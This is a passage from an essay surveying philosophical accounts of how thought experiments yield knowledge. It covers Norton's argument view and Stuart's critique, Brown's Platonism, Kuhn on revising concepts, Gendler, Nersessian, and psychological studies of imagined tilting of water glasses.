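One pair concerns the size of the universe. Aristotle argued that an infinite universe could not rotate. In his thought experiment, an infinitely long pointer turns beside an infinitely long straight line, starting parallel to it. After a turn of 20 degrees they have met, but they had already met at 10 degrees, at 5, and at every smaller angle above zero. There is no first angle at which they meet, so Aristotle concluded that they never do, which is absurd. Archytas, a Pythagorean, argued for the opposite side by asking whether a man at the edge of a finite universe could stretch out his hand, much as Lucretius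 later asked about a spear. Both arguments rest on a false assumption. Archytas made the same mistake as Lucretius, and Aristotle assumed that if the pointer meets the line, there must be a smallest angle at which it does. The pointer can cross the line at every angle above zero without there being a smallest such angle, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero.

Another pair concerns a helicopter rotor. The lift equals the mass of air that the rotor pushes down each second times the speed of that air, say *m* times *v*. If the rotor's radius doubles and its rate of turning halves, it sweeps four times the area and the air moves at half the speed. The mass moved per second is then 4*m* / 2 = 2*m*, and the lift is unchanged at 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*. Repeating this without end gives an infinitely large rotor that stands still and holds the helicopter up with no power. But a rotor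 of ordinary size that stands still gives no lift, however many times its radius is doubled, so an infinite rotor at rest should give none. Norton blames the assumption that the endless series of moving rotors arrives at a possible physical system, since lift needs a current of air and there is none at the limit.

A third pair comes from relativity, according to which a moving object contracts along its direction of motion. Einstein concluded that the rim of a spinning disk measures more than π times its diameter, because measuring rods laid along the rim contract, so more of them are needed to go round. Joseph Petzoldt suggested to him in 1919 that the disk is like a set of nested rings, which themselves contract, so the rim measures less than π times the diameter. Norton sides with Einstein, because a rigid ring would shatter if it were set spinning.

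Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, adds a single thought experiment that leads to a false conclusion. Someone cuts a long rod out of a metal plate, which leaves a slot that the rod just fits. Far from any gravity, the rod drifts slantwise towards the slot while staying parallel to it. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving partly along its own length, so it contracts and slips through easily. Seen from the rod, the plate is moving, so the slot contracts and the rod cannot pass. These results contradict each other, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that moving bodies do not contract. The mistake is the tacit premise that the two views differ only in which object moves. According to relativity, a rod and slot that are parallel as seen from the plate are not parallel as seen from the rod, so the longer rod passes through the slot at an angle.

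This has the same structure as Galileo's proof. Several plausible assumptions lead to a contradiction, and the telling directs attention to one of them. Most people blame the right assumption in the case of the stones but the wrong one in the case of the rod. Norton uses the comparison against anyone who thinks imagination has a special power to identify the false assumption, since that power, if it exists, failed with the rod without any sign that it had.

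### The reliability argument

Norton derives his most ambitious argument from such failures, and it does not depend on his empiricism. Thought experiments sometimes err, yet people can use them reliably, meaning that they sometimes have good reason to believe the outcome. A long record of success would give them that reason, as it would for an oracle whose workings nobody understood. But thought experiments have no such record, because defenders of nearly every theory, true or false, have found some in their favour. So the good ones must have a mark that distinguishes them from the bad.

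Norton argues that the mark of a good thought experiment must lie in the thought experiment itself. It can't be the author's fame or a place on an approved list, because readers judge a thought experiment by working through its text. It can't depend on every detail either, since Newton's bucket gives the same result whether it is made of wood or leather. A good thought experiment therefore has a structure that it shares with other good ones, and content that can vary freely. Norton calls any system of such structures a logic, in the widest sense. The structure also has to explain why the conclusion deserves belief, and the obvious candidates are structures that preserve truth or make the conclusion probable. He expects the familiar deductive and inductive logics to be enough. Scientists have used thought experiments for centuries and Mach analysed them more than a hundred years ago, so logicians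 would probably have noticed by now if they involved some other form of inference.

The argument explains well why a mysterious faculty would be of little use. If people sometimes saw the laws of nature directly and sometimes only seemed to, they would need a way to tell the difference, and that method, rather than the faculty, would justify their beliefs.

The mark itself is less useful than Norton suggests. In his own examples of failed thought experiments, the fault he identifies is a false premise. The rod and slot argument is valid, and a reader who doesn't know how relativity treats slanted objects could study its text for years without finding anything wrong. A logic can certify the steps, but the truth of the premises depends on facts outside the text. The argument view still provides a list of places to look for errors, which is more than its rivals offer.

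### Three objections

Critics object that the rebuilt argument may come after the fact. A philosopher can find premises that lead to any conclusion, so rebuilding the argument is little evidence of how anyone reached it. Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, gives an example from Einstein. Moving a magnet past a wire produces the same current as moving the wire past the magnet, although the physics of the time explained the two cases quite differently. Stuart says that the imagining ends when the thinker sees that the currents are the same. Norton's version starts from that observation, adds a rule that theories should not distinguish what nobody can observe to be different and a history of failed attempts to detect absolute rest, and concludes that electrodynamics should do without absolute speeds.

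Norton replies that the text of a typical thought experiment gives the reader the steps of an argument, and that nothing else that happens in the reader's mind yields more than the argument does. This is convincing for Galileo's stones. For the magnet, Stuart has at least shown that it matters where we take the thought experiment to end. His example does not weaken Norton's claim about justification, because Einstein's conclusion did need those further premises.

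A second objection is that people do not feel themselves inferring anything. They picture the stones and see what happens. Norton answers that picturing something does not guarantee that it could happen. He can vividly imagine an electric motor driving a generator that powers the motor and has current to spare, even picturing a brass meter that shows the surplus, but such a machine is impossible. Since a vivid picture can accompany a false result, and since replacing the stones with cannon balls would change nothing, he concludes that the picture persuades people without justifying the result.

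Some psychologists and philosophers say instead that people reason with mental models, representations of a situation that they can change step by step. Someone who is told that the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife is to the right of it pictures the three in a row and sees that the fork is to the left of the knife. Norton doesn't object to this, because the row is a template that can hold any three objects, so by his definition it belongs to a logic.

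That reply invites the third objection, that Norton has stretched "argument" until the claim is empty. If every orderly way of getting from one belief to another counts as an argument, then thought experiments are arguments by definition. Stuart adds that Norton even allows for arguments that only some future logic could assess, and an ideal future logic could presumably accommodate any inference. Norton does set a limit, since he doesn't count a bare list of approved inferences with nothing in common as a logic, but the limit is generous. The wide claim is hard to refute but says little, so his better defence is that he also makes a narrower one, that ordinary deduction and induction are enough for every thought experiment in science. This narrower claim rests on a survey of cases, and a single counterexample would refute it. Norton (2021) reports that critics have spent thirty years looking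 for one without success.

### Norton against Norton

Stuart's more damaging point is that the argument view is hard to reconcile with Norton's own theory of induction. Norton holds that no general form makes an inductive inference good. If one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 degrees Celsius, it is reasonable to infer that all pure samples do. If one sample of wax melts at 91 degrees, it isn't reasonable to infer that all wax does, since there are many kinds of wax. Both inferences have the form "this sample has the property, so all samples have it", but the first is reasonable because samples of a chemical element generally have the same melting point. Norton calls this the material theory of induction because facts about the subject matter, not the form, justify the inference.

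The reliability argument was based on the opposite view, that the mark of a good thought experiment is its form, which readers can recognise in the text. The two views agree about deductive thought experiments, since the form of a deduction guarantees that it preserves truth, but they conflict about inductive ones. In another of Einstein's cases, a man in a closed chest cannot tell whether the chest is standing on the earth or accelerating through empty space. To draw a general principle from this, one has to assume that the chest is typical and that what holds for the things the man tries holds for everything he could try. Whether those assumptions are safe depends on physics, not on the form of the inference. In an earlier article, *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016), Stuart argued that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment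 in any deep sense.

Stuart proposes to keep the argument view for deductive thought experiments. For the others, it would cover only the step from the imagined case to the general conclusion. Other theories would explain how people invent and carry out thought experiments and what makes someone good at it. Norton accepts that there is a conflict but thinks that the repair is small. The mark will have to include background facts as well as form, but he leaves the details to others and concedes nothing else. He welcomes Stuart's wider questions but says that they go beyond his own question of where the knowledge from thought experiments comes from.

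The repair looks larger than Norton admits. The mark was supposed to lie within the text, so that a reader could judge a thought experiment without outside help. If background facts are part of the mark, that is no longer possible, and the same text may deserve belief in one setting and not in another. Readers can't tell from Galileo's passage, for example, whether two tied stones behave like falling bodies in general. Stones in air nearly do, but steel balls in honey don't. Norton himself, on his website, blames one thought experiment for decades of confused science because its users misjudged which features of the imagined case were typical. The revised view is still an argument view, because it keeps the claim that the knowledge comes from the premises and from reasoning about them. But it gives up the claim that readers can recognise a good thought experiment by its form alone.

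If a thought experiment is an argument, its conclusion can always be new to the thinker, as the contradiction was to Simplicio. But the conclusion can go beyond the premises only if some step is ampliative, meaning that its premises don't guarantee its conclusion. Galileo took such steps when he went from tied stones to all stones, and from water and air to the vacuum. Imagining the case doesn't make these steps less risky. Norton thinks that arguments can also force people to change their concepts. His example is Bertrand Russell's proof that the natural concept of a set, on which every property defines a set, leads to a contradiction.

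Norton lists Stevin's chain among the deductive thought experiments, so on Norton's view the imagined loop gave Stevin no support for his law beyond what the premises gave.

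## The view that some thought experiments give direct insight into laws of nature

In 1986, James Robert Brown, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, and Norton independently reached almost opposite views. Brown accepts that thought experiments often rely on background knowledge, as Stevin's relies on the impossibility of perpetual motion. But he holds that in a few, people perceive a law of nature directly, with what he calls the mind's eye, and that no argument from experience could replace this perception.

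### Which thought experiments Brown means

Brown sorts thought experiments by what they do to theories. Some refute a theory, as when Einstein, at sixteen, imagined catching up with a beam of light and could not fit what he would see into the physics of his day. Others support a new theory, as Stevin's wreath supports the law of slopes. Newton's spheres give a less direct kind of support. He imagined two spheres joined by a cord in an otherwise empty universe, with tension in the cord although the spheres stay the same distance apart. For Brown, this only supplies something to explain, and Newton then explains it by proposing that the spheres are rotating relative to space itself.

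A very small number of thought experiments refute one theory and establish its successor at the same time. Brown calls these Platonic, after Plato's doctrine that the mind can know things outside space and time. His main example is Galileo's tied stones. It refutes Aristotle's theory by deriving a contradiction from it, and Brown thinks it is then obvious that all bodies fall at the same speed.

The Platonic category may not be a fundamental one. Grundmann (2015), in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*, reports the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom's objection that whether a supporting thought experiment also counts as Platonic depends only on whether somebody already held a rival theory. Pappus had given a wrong rule for slopes, so Stevin's wreath would presumably count as Platonic if Stevin had aimed it at Pappus. It is hard to see how Stevin's aim could change what his reader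 perceives.

### The argument from Galileo's stones

Brown argues for this view by elimination. Galileo's thought experiment takes people from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's without new data, and the old data do not imply Galileo's theory. It is also not a truth of logic that all bodies fall equally fast. Red things could have fallen faster than blue ones, and Galileo's reasoning would not refute that theory, because tying two red things together does not make a redder thing. In his 1991 book *The Laboratory of the Mind*, Brown also denies that Galileo merely made the simplest repair to Aristotle's theory. He claims that people had better reason to believe Galileo's theory just after the thought experiment than to believe Aristotle's just before it, and a preference for small repairs would not explain why.

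Brown concludes by elimination that people grasp a priori that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate. By a priori he means that their reason for believing it does not come from the senses, though they may still need experience to acquire the concepts. For example, people learn what red is by seeing it, but they need no further observation to know that red is a colour.

Brown adds that Galileo's reasoning works for more than weight. Weight is an extensive property, meaning that its amounts add up when bodies are joined, so two bodies of 50 kilograms make one of 100. Temperature is not extensive, since two bodies at 50 degrees do not make one at 100. Brown claims that the same contradiction arises in any theory that says bodies fall faster when they have more of some extensive property. If taller bodies fell faster, for example, a long pole might fall at a speed of 8 and a short one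 at 4. With the short pole fixed on top of the long one, the whole would be taller than either and should fall faster than 8, yet the short pole should also slow the long one down. Brown thinks this general result goes too far beyond anything people have experienced to rest on empirical premises.

It is also too strong, since heavier steel balls do fall faster in honey, and this involves no contradiction. Brown's generalisation needs the same tacit premises as Galileo's proof and fails where they fail. It does not help with properties that do not add when bodies are joined. In the 1980s some physicists proposed a "fifth force" that would make bodies of different chemical composition fall at slightly different rates. Brown leaves readers to decide whether Galileo's reasoning would refute this. It seems that it would not, since an aluminium ball tied to a copper one has a mixed composition,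 and the theory predicts that the pair would fall at a speed in between. Physicists looked for the force with sensitive instruments and found no good evidence of it.

### What there is to perceive

People can perceive laws of nature only if laws are the sort of thing that can be perceived. David Hume thought that a law is only a regularity that people have noticed and come to expect, such as that ravens are black. Brown objects that some regularities are accidents. Suppose every book that is ever in Bob's office is in English. A visitor can safely predict the language of the next book, but no law of nature requires it to be in English.

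Brown prefers a theory of laws that David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley proposed independently in the 1970s. A universal is a property that many things can share, such as being a raven or being black. On this theory, a law is a link between two universals, written N(F, G), which makes anything that is F also G. The law implies that all Fs are Gs, but all Fs can also be Gs by accident, without a law. In Tooley's version, which Brown adopts, universals exist outside space and time.

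The logician Kurt Gödel held that people have something like a perception of mathematical objects, which are not in space and time either. His evidence was that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". If the mind can perceive some abstract things, Brown argues, it may be able to perceive laws as well. In his account, a physicist who runs a real experiment starts by seeing something, perhaps a thermometer reading, and goes from there to a statement of the result, while the thinker in a Platonic thought experiment starts by seeing a law. Norton agrees that people picture the falling stones but denies that they see anything else.

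The step from perceiving numbers to perceiving laws is weak. Grundmann points out that people can see some light waves, and ultraviolet light consists of light waves, yet nobody sees ultraviolet. Laws also differ from mathematical truths in that, on the theory Brown adopts, they could have been otherwise. In another possible world, being F might make a thing something other than G. Knowing a law therefore requires knowing which possible world is ours, and Grundmann argues that perceiving abstract things cannot settle that. A few truths that could have been otherwise, such as "I am here", need no observation because the meaning of the words guarantees them, but meaning does not guarantee that all bodies fall at the same rate.

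A Platonist could reply that the laws of nature are necessary after all, though Grundmann knows of nobody who holds both views. People can easily conceive of light travelling twice as fast as it does, so this Platonist would have to give up the assumption, which many thought experiments rely on, that what people can conceive is a guide to what is possible.

### Trained imagination

Hardly anyone disputes that Galileo's readers receive no new data, but philosophers disagree about whether their past experience is enough to account for what they learn. Norton thinks it is, because it supplies tacit premises. Grundmann thinks a Platonist can resist this, since it is hard to believe that everyone who sees Galileo's point relies on general knowledge of how the speeds of joined bodies combine.

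He takes another explanation, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, more seriously. A hiker wonders whether she can jump across a stream, imagines the jump, and judges that she would make it. If her imagination is reliable, she now knows that she can, without having inferred it from statements about jumping. She could have done this at home in a chair, but her knowledge still comes from experience, because years of running and jumping trained her imagination. Readers may imagine the slow stone holding back the fast one in much the same way. Gendler has suggested that people might also have an inborn feel for how bodies move, which would come neither from the reader's own experience nor from contact with abstract laws. Brown's elimination covers only data and logic, so it does not rule out a trained imagination or an inborn feel for motion.

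His claim about the simplest repair is also hard to support. Simplicio still has doubts after hearing the whole proof, and Salviati goes on to cite falls through water and air. Modern readers learned the answer at school, so their sense that it is obvious is poor evidence of what someone could learn from the thought experiment alone.

### Pictures and darts

Brown replies that even if Norton can turn every thought experiment into an argument, this does not show that thought experiments are arguments. We judge which of two people is bigger by looking at them. Even if someone showed that the bigger person always has more molecules, we would still not be counting molecules. Brown then turns to mathematics to find a case where argument is not enough.

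Brown starts with the formula 1 + 2 + 3 + ... + *n* = *n*²/2 + *n*/2. His picture has rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n* unit squares, stacked from top to bottom and aligned on the left. A straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right corner cuts off a triangle of area *n*²/2. Half of the last square in each row lies beyond the line, which adds *n*/2. With four rows this gives 8 + 2 = 10. The textbook proof uses mathematical induction, which is a form of deduction despite its name. It shows that the formula holds for 1, and that if it holds for any number it holds for the next. Brown does not see that proof in the picture. When he asks audiences of mathematicians, about half say they do, and he admits that this leaves him and Norton at a standoff.

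His bolder example concerns the number of points on a line. No list, even an endless one, can include them all, so there are more of them than counting numbers. According to the continuum hypothesis, no infinite size lies between the two. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. In 1986 the mathematician Christopher Freiling argued against it with a thought experiment about darts.

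If the continuum hypothesis is true, there is an unusual way of ordering the points between 0 and 1 so that the points before any given one would fit on a list. Suppose we throw two darts at random at this line. The second dart has no chance of hitting one of the listed points that come before the first dart's point, because we can cover the first listed point with an interval of length 0.0005, the next with one half as long, and so on. Together the intervals cover at most 0.001 of the line, and we could have made that total as small as we like. Neither throw affects the other, so the first dart likewise has no chance of hitting a point that comes before the second dart's. But unless both darts hit the same point, one of the two points must come before the other. So if the hypothesis were true, something with no chance of happening would happen practically every time, and Freiling therefore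 rejected it.

Brown says the thought experiment cannot be a deduction from established premises, since the axioms do not settle the matter, and that it feels too tight to be induction. He concludes that it is not an argument and that people must have an intuition at some point in it, though he does not know where. He suspects that they perceive the randomness and independence of the darts, and compares them to workers who can tell male day-old chicks from female ones without knowing what they see.

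As Brown acknowledges, only a minority of mathematicians accept the refutation. The standard theory of probability assigns no probability, not even zero, to the set of pairs in which one point comes before the other in this ordering, so there are no two zeros to add. Brown answers that the randomness of the darts is not the concept that the standard theory defines. Even if he is right, Norton can treat the refutation as an ordinary deduction, because Freiling stated his intuition about the darts as a new axiom. That leaves the question of what justifies the axiom. Norton's empiricism offers no obvious source for it, but many mathematicians who have thought about the darts do not see that it is true.

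### How anyone would catch a mistake

Brown does not claim that the mind's eye is always right. Ordinary eyes also deceive people, and Gödel thought that the paradoxes of set theory trouble mathematics hardly more than illusions trouble physics. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, but people can catch mistakes of sight by moving closer, touching the object or asking someone else to look. Newton was sure that there could be a tension in the cord between his spheres in an empty universe, while George Berkeley and Mach denied that there would be any unless the spheres moved together. Nobody can settle that disagreement by looking, because nobody can observe an empty universe.

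*Norton-Brown Tartışması Bağlamında Bilimsel Düşünce Deneyleri* (Yardımcı, 2020), an article in Turkish, recounts a more general objection by the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Anyone who supports a principle with an imagined experiment relies on a result they have only predicted, and their only basis for the prediction is their belief in the principle. One can test a supposed insight by actually dropping things, but then the evidence comes from the real experiment.

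Norton's own reply is that we don't need to suppose people have a faculty of direct insight into laws of nature, just as nobody would believe in an oracle whose every prediction people could infer from ordinary experience.

Yardımcı, to whom Brown's account seems truer to thought experiments and to science, nonetheless sides with Brown. Brown and Yiftach Fehige defend the Platonic view in the 2023 revision of their article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One objection is that the view offers no way to tell good thought experiments from bad. They reply that neither rationalists nor empiricists have a theory of when intuitions are reliable. They say some rules are easy to state, such as that drunk or inattentive people will not intuit much of value, and they expect psychology to supply more. Nenad Miščević, who also gives intuitions a role, asks why anyone would still need a Platonic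 realm once psychology has supplied those rules. Another objection is that universals are an extravagance. Brown and Fehige reply that a Platonist infers them as the best explanation of what thought experiments achieve. The strength of this reply depends on how good that explanation is.

Brown also points out that people in antiquity saw perfectly well despite having badly mistaken theories of sight. Grundmann accepts this, and he considers none of the general objections to perceiving abstract things fatal. One objection is that abstract things do not act on brains, so the facts could differ without anyone's beliefs differing. For arithmetic, one can answer that seven plus five could not have been anything but twelve, so someone who firmly believes it runs no risk of the fact being otherwise. Brown cannot give that answer for laws of nature as long as he holds that they could have been different.

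### Häggqvist's objections

Häggqvist (2007), in *The A Priori Thesis*, objects that the Platonic view covers too few thought experiments to answer the general question of how people learn from them. He also finds it unclear what the view is supposed to explain. If it does explain something, he argues, the proposed faculty for seeing laws raises harder questions than it answers. It also seems to make thought experiments unnecessary, since a person who can see laws should not have to imagine tied stones first. He also argues that Brown's account does not even fit Galileo's case.

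Nobody has explained why picturing two stones and a string should reveal a law of nature, or why picturing other things so rarely does. A Platonist might say that the stones help the mind see the law as a telescope helps the eye see distant objects, but opticians can explain how a telescope does this. Grundmann asks why physicists, if they can perceive laws this way, learn so few fundamental laws by doing so and do most of their work with real experiments, when on Gödel's view mathematicians know all their axioms by intuition.

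If Brown is right, someone can know that a conclusion is true even when it goes beyond both their premises and all the evidence. Norton lets conclusions go beyond the premises only where experience makes them probable. Brown drops that condition and relies instead on a capacity whose mechanism nobody has described.

### Arthur's middle position

Arthur (1999), in *On thought experiments as a priori science*, agrees with Brown that some thought experiments give a priori knowledge, but does not agree that anyone perceives universals. He also thinks, against Norton, that thought experiments may have essential parts that people cannot put into sentences. He traces the knowledge to what the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called natural interpretations, descriptions so habitual that people take them for what they see. For example, when a stone drops from a tower, people say they see it fall straight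 down. But if the earth turns, the stone is also travelling sideways with the tower at hundreds of metres a second, and "straight down" only describes its path relative to the tower. On Arthur's account, a thought experiment shows that a habitual description leads to a contradiction, and suggests a new description that does not.

For the tied stones, the habitual description might be that a body presses down with its weight while falling, as it does on a balance. This would explain why Simplicio insists that the small stone adds its weight to the large one, and why Salviati answers with his examples of the hemp and the lance. Brown's retelling omits these remarks. If the stones fall side by side without pressing on each other, the string pulls on neither, and the contradiction disappears.

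This account needs no special faculty, and it explains more of Galileo's text than Brown's does. It is less clear that the resulting knowledge is a priori. Other descriptions would also remove the contradiction, including one on which speed depends on density, and Galileo needed observations in water and air to choose between them. Thought alone can show only that the old description is contradictory. Arthur (2012) connects his account with Leibniz's view that people reason with partly confused concepts and keep trying to make their components explicit (*epistemology of science*, a page on his university's website). In Galileo's case the confused concept would be weight.

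## How imagining a case can change concepts or bring out unspoken knowledge

Arthur's idea that Simplicio had a confused concept of weight has a well-known forerunner in *A Function for Thought Experiment* (1964), by the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn described how an imagined case can make people give up a concept they had used all their lives. He argued that in doing so they learn about their concepts and the world at once, without making any new observations.

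### Kuhn and the word "faster"

Kuhn took his first example from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who showed children pairs of toy cars and asked which was faster. Suppose a red car takes ten seconds to reach the end of the table. A blue car sets off four seconds after it but takes only seven seconds, so it arrives one second later. Young children tended to call the red car faster because it got there first. But they also called a car faster when they saw it racing along. These two uses of "faster" agree as long as the cars start together, run the same course and keep a steady speed. In this case they conflict, and a child who uses both has to say that each car is faster than the other.

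Galileo put adults in a similar position in his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632). One body falls straight down while another slides down a smooth slope from the same height, and Salviati asks which is faster. Aristotle had said that the quicker of two things covers an equal distance in less time. Suppose the drop is 5 metres, the slope is 10 metres long, and a falling body gains 10 metres per second every second. The falling body lands after 1 second and the sliding one after 2. The sliding body takes 1.41 seconds to cover the first 5 metres of the slope, so by Aristotle's test the falling body is quicker. But the sliding body covers the last 5 metres in 0.59 seconds, so by the same test the sliding body is quicker. Both reach the bottom at 10 metres per second, and both average 5 metres per second.

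Kuhn denied that Aristotle's concept was simply contradictory, like that of a square circle. If everything moved at a steady speed, Aristotle's test would give a single answer in every case. It fails because real bodies speed up and slow down. People who relied on the test were tacitly assuming something false about how bodies move, so they could not correct the concept without also correcting a belief about nature.

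This also explains why the Aristotelians needed no new data. They had all seen falling things speed up, but had never had to fit that experience to the word "faster". Kuhn thought that the imagined case turned a vague sense of trouble into a definite contradiction. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that thought experiments and laboratory experiments can both "disclose nature's failure to conform to a previously held set of expectations" and suggest how to revise the expectations.

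Galileo's example of the slopes is better at showing that one word covers two concepts than at supplying good replacements for it. Galileo had one replacement available because scholars at Oxford had already worked out a concept of speed at an instant in the fourteenth century.

### A new concept or a tidier one

Average speed required no new concepts, because it is distance divided by time, and any Aristotelian could talk about both. Speed at an instant is harder to define, since a body covers no distance in an instant. In 1335 the Oxford scholar William Heytesbury defined it by the distance the body would cover in a given time if it kept moving at the speed it has at that instant. This is circular because it mentions the speed being defined, but one can instead say "if it stopped speeding up or slowing down at that instant". A writer could therefore replace the new term with a long phrase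 made of old words. This can't be done for Mendel's hereditary factors, because no phrase about the shapes of peas means the same as "factor".

By this standard, Kuhn's example tidies up old concepts, which is still useful. A child with only the old word cannot say that the red car arrived first although the blue car was faster, and a physicist without the concept of speed at an instant would find it very awkward to ask how speed grows during a fall.

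Philosophers have used thought experiments to separate concepts in ethics too. In 1971, Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged the argument that abortion is wrong because a fetus is an innocent person and every innocent person has a right to life. She imagined that music lovers kidnap you in your sleep and connect you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. The violinist has a right to life, yet most people think you may disconnect yourself. If they are right, a right to life does not automatically include a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. Opponents can reply that pregnancy is unlike the kidnapping, but that would not undermine the distinction between the two rights. The distinction uses only ordinary words, and the argument had persuaded people partly because they had not drawn it.

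The historian Jürgen Renn holds that scientists generally make new concepts by reinterpreting inherited tools, and that this takes a community many years. Weinstein (2025), in *Einstein, Evolution of Knowledge, and the Anthropocene*, objects that having the tools is different from seeing a new use for them. Her point also applies to "faster". The old vocabulary could express the distinction, but the people who spoke it were not necessarily about to do so.

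Norton objects that Kuhn's account covers too few cases. Mach, for instance, used a thought experiment that didn't require anyone's concepts to change. It showed that if one body has the same mass as a second, and the second has the same mass as a third, then the first and third also have equal mass, since otherwise one could get energy from nothing.

### Gendler and the neighbour's living room

Gendler defends imagination as a source of new beliefs without relying on a change of concepts. On her account, people who contemplate an imagined case ask themselves what they would expect if they met it, and find out by imagining it. One example in *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004) asks readers to think of their neighbour's living room. If someone took out all the furniture, could four elephants fit in comfortably? Most people picture the elephants in the room and reach an answer.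 They have never considered the question before, and the answer is a fact about a particular room that could have been otherwise. Gendler argues that such a belief can be justified even though the person has not inferred it from anything they already knew. She calls the process quasi-observational because the mental image partly takes the place of seeing.

Psychologists have some evidence against the idea that people answer the elephant question by estimating the floor area and dividing by the size of an elephant. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, whose work Gendler draws on, showed eight adults pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object. When they did, people took about one second to answer if the two views had the same orientation and four to six seconds if they differed by 180 degrees. Between those extremes, the time rose linearly with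 the angle. We would expect this pattern if people turned the object in their heads at a steady rate, but would have no reason to expect it if they compared two lists of features.

But people can't inspect a mental image as freely as a picture. In 1985 Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg briefly showed 15 people a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. None of them could find the second animal in their mental image, but all 15 found it after drawing the figure from memory and looking at the drawing. In later experiments, some people found the second animal in their mental image when given hints. So people seem to store an image together with an interpretation, which makes it harder to discover something new in a mental image than in a real drawing.

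Norton asks Gendler why anyone should trust the results of such an exercise. Gendler claims only that the process is reliable enough in certain contexts, and that it can go wrong. Her answer therefore depends heavily on which contexts those are, and her elephant example does not identify them.

### Nersessian's mental models

*Why Do Thought Experiments Work?* (Nersessian, 1991) draws on research into how people understand stories. Experiments suggested that readers build a mental model of the situation a story describes, rather than only storing its sentences. In one kind of study, people learned the floor plan of a building and then read about someone walking through it. They were quicker to answer questions about objects near the character's current location, as if following the character through the rooms. Such a model works like the imagined row of fork, plate and knife, but it preserves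 temporal and causal relations as well as spatial ones, so changing one part affects the others.

Nersessian sees a published thought experiment as a set of instructions for building such a model and running it. The writer leaves out irrelevant details, such as the colour of Galileo's stones. The reader then imagines how the situation changes step by step, using general knowledge of how things usually go. She suggests that this makes relevant consequences much easier to find than deriving them from a long list of statements, perhaps because it uses some of the same mechanisms as perception. If the consequences conflict, the reader can also see which concept caused the conflict.

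Nersessian regards Galileo's extrapolation to a vacuum as a kind of thought experiment, because nobody in his time could carry out the last step in a laboratory. If air has a density of 1, water 800, wood 600 and lead 10,000, then lead loses 8 per cent of its weight in water, while wood would lose more than all of its weight and so floats. In air, wood loses about 0.17 per cent and lead 0.01 per cent. As the medium gets thinner, both losses approach zero, and so does the difference between them. This is a weak example for her purposes, though, since a reader can follow the percentages on paper without picturing any wood or lead.

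Like Norton's other critics, Nersessian objects that the argument comes only after someone has run the thought experiment. She adds that the argument leaves out how the storyteller guided the reader. She admits that her own account was a sketch, because psychologists then knew very little about how people run mental models. Experiments are needed to find out whether running a mental model can give people something that their stated beliefs do not contain.

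### Tilting imagined glasses

The best-known experiments on this use two cylindrical glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, filled with water to the same level. If you tip both at the same rate, which spills first? Aronowitz and Lombrozo (2020) begin *Learning Through Simulation* with this problem and note that people often get it wrong.

The wide glass spills first. The surface of the water stays level as the glass tilts, so the water climbs one side and sinks on the other, and at a given angle it climbs further in a wider glass. Suppose both glasses are 12 centimetres tall and hold water to a height of 8, so the water must climb 4 centimetres to reach the rim. A glass 8 centimetres across spills at 45 degrees, and one 4 centimetres across spills at about 63.

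In 1999 Daniel Schwartz and John Black asked people to hold an empty glass, imagine water in it up to a mark, close their eyes and tilt the glass until the imagined water would reach the rim. Participants tilted each glass separately, and they correctly tilted the narrow one further. People who only imagined the tilting did as well as those who moved a real glass. So people who are wrong about the glasses when they answer in words can be right when they tilt a glass, or imagine tilting it, with no feedback from any water.

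The obvious source of this ability is years of pouring drinks, but imagined water does not match that experience perfectly. In a related experiment, people tilted glasses with weighted bottoms and consistently stopped too early. The further they tipped such a glass, the harder its weight twisted against the hand, which seems to have made them imagine the water rising faster. They had no sign that this cue was misleading.

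A later study, by Igor Bascandziev in 2024, comes closer to the thought experiments of physics. It concerned the common but mistaken idea that a thrown object carries an inner push, or impetus, that keeps it going until it runs out. In two experiments with 1,149 participants in all, Bascandziev used some imagined situations that tend to prompt the correct expectation and others that tend to prompt the impetus idea. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), reports that many participants gave inconsistent answers and were afterwards less likely to judge by impetus. How much they improved depended on how far the task made them compare the outcomes and argue about them. Imagining the situations exposed the conflict between their expectations, and explicit reasoning did much to correct the mistake, which is close to what Kuhn had described,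 on a small scale.

Neither result shows that imagination is reliable in general. In *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, Kinberg and Levy criticise philosophers who treat it as a black box that we may trust because it is usually right. They cite psychological evidence against that assumption, question one of its main case studies, and doubt that evolution would have made imagination reliable. The weighted glasses support their caution, because imagination worked well for ordinary glasses, which people have handled thousands of times and spill when they make a mistake, but less well as soon as the glass felt unfamiliar.

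### Whether running a model is drawing an inference

Norton counts a mental model as an argument because it works like a template, and he adds that a template can contain facts about the world. Someone who goes straight from "Socrates is human" to "Socrates is mortal" is using "humans are mortal" as a rule, although people learned this fact from experience. In the same way, a feel for pouring could act as a rule that leads from the width of a glass to the angle at which it pours. The rule's content would still come from past experience, and the step would still be an inference.

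He also doubts that thought experiments in science need such models. A scientist must be able to convey a thought experiment in a few words, and others must be able to check the outcome. He thinks this requires more secure reasoning than people use when they lay a table. He knows of no thought experiment in science that depends essentially on mental modelling.

The glasses are awkward for Norton's claim about what goes on in the thinker's head. If the tilting is an argument with a tacit premise, the premise must be something like "a narrower glass has to tip further". Yet people who tilt correctly often deny this when asked. *Knowing by Imagining a Hypothetical Scenario* makes the objection more general, arguing that people who imagine a case draw on representations they do not clearly believe, so they may not have enough beliefs to serve as premises for an inference. Norton could reply that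 people can hold a premise in their motor skills without being able to state it. But he would then be counting a skill as a premise, which would make "argument" even broader than his critics already complained it was.

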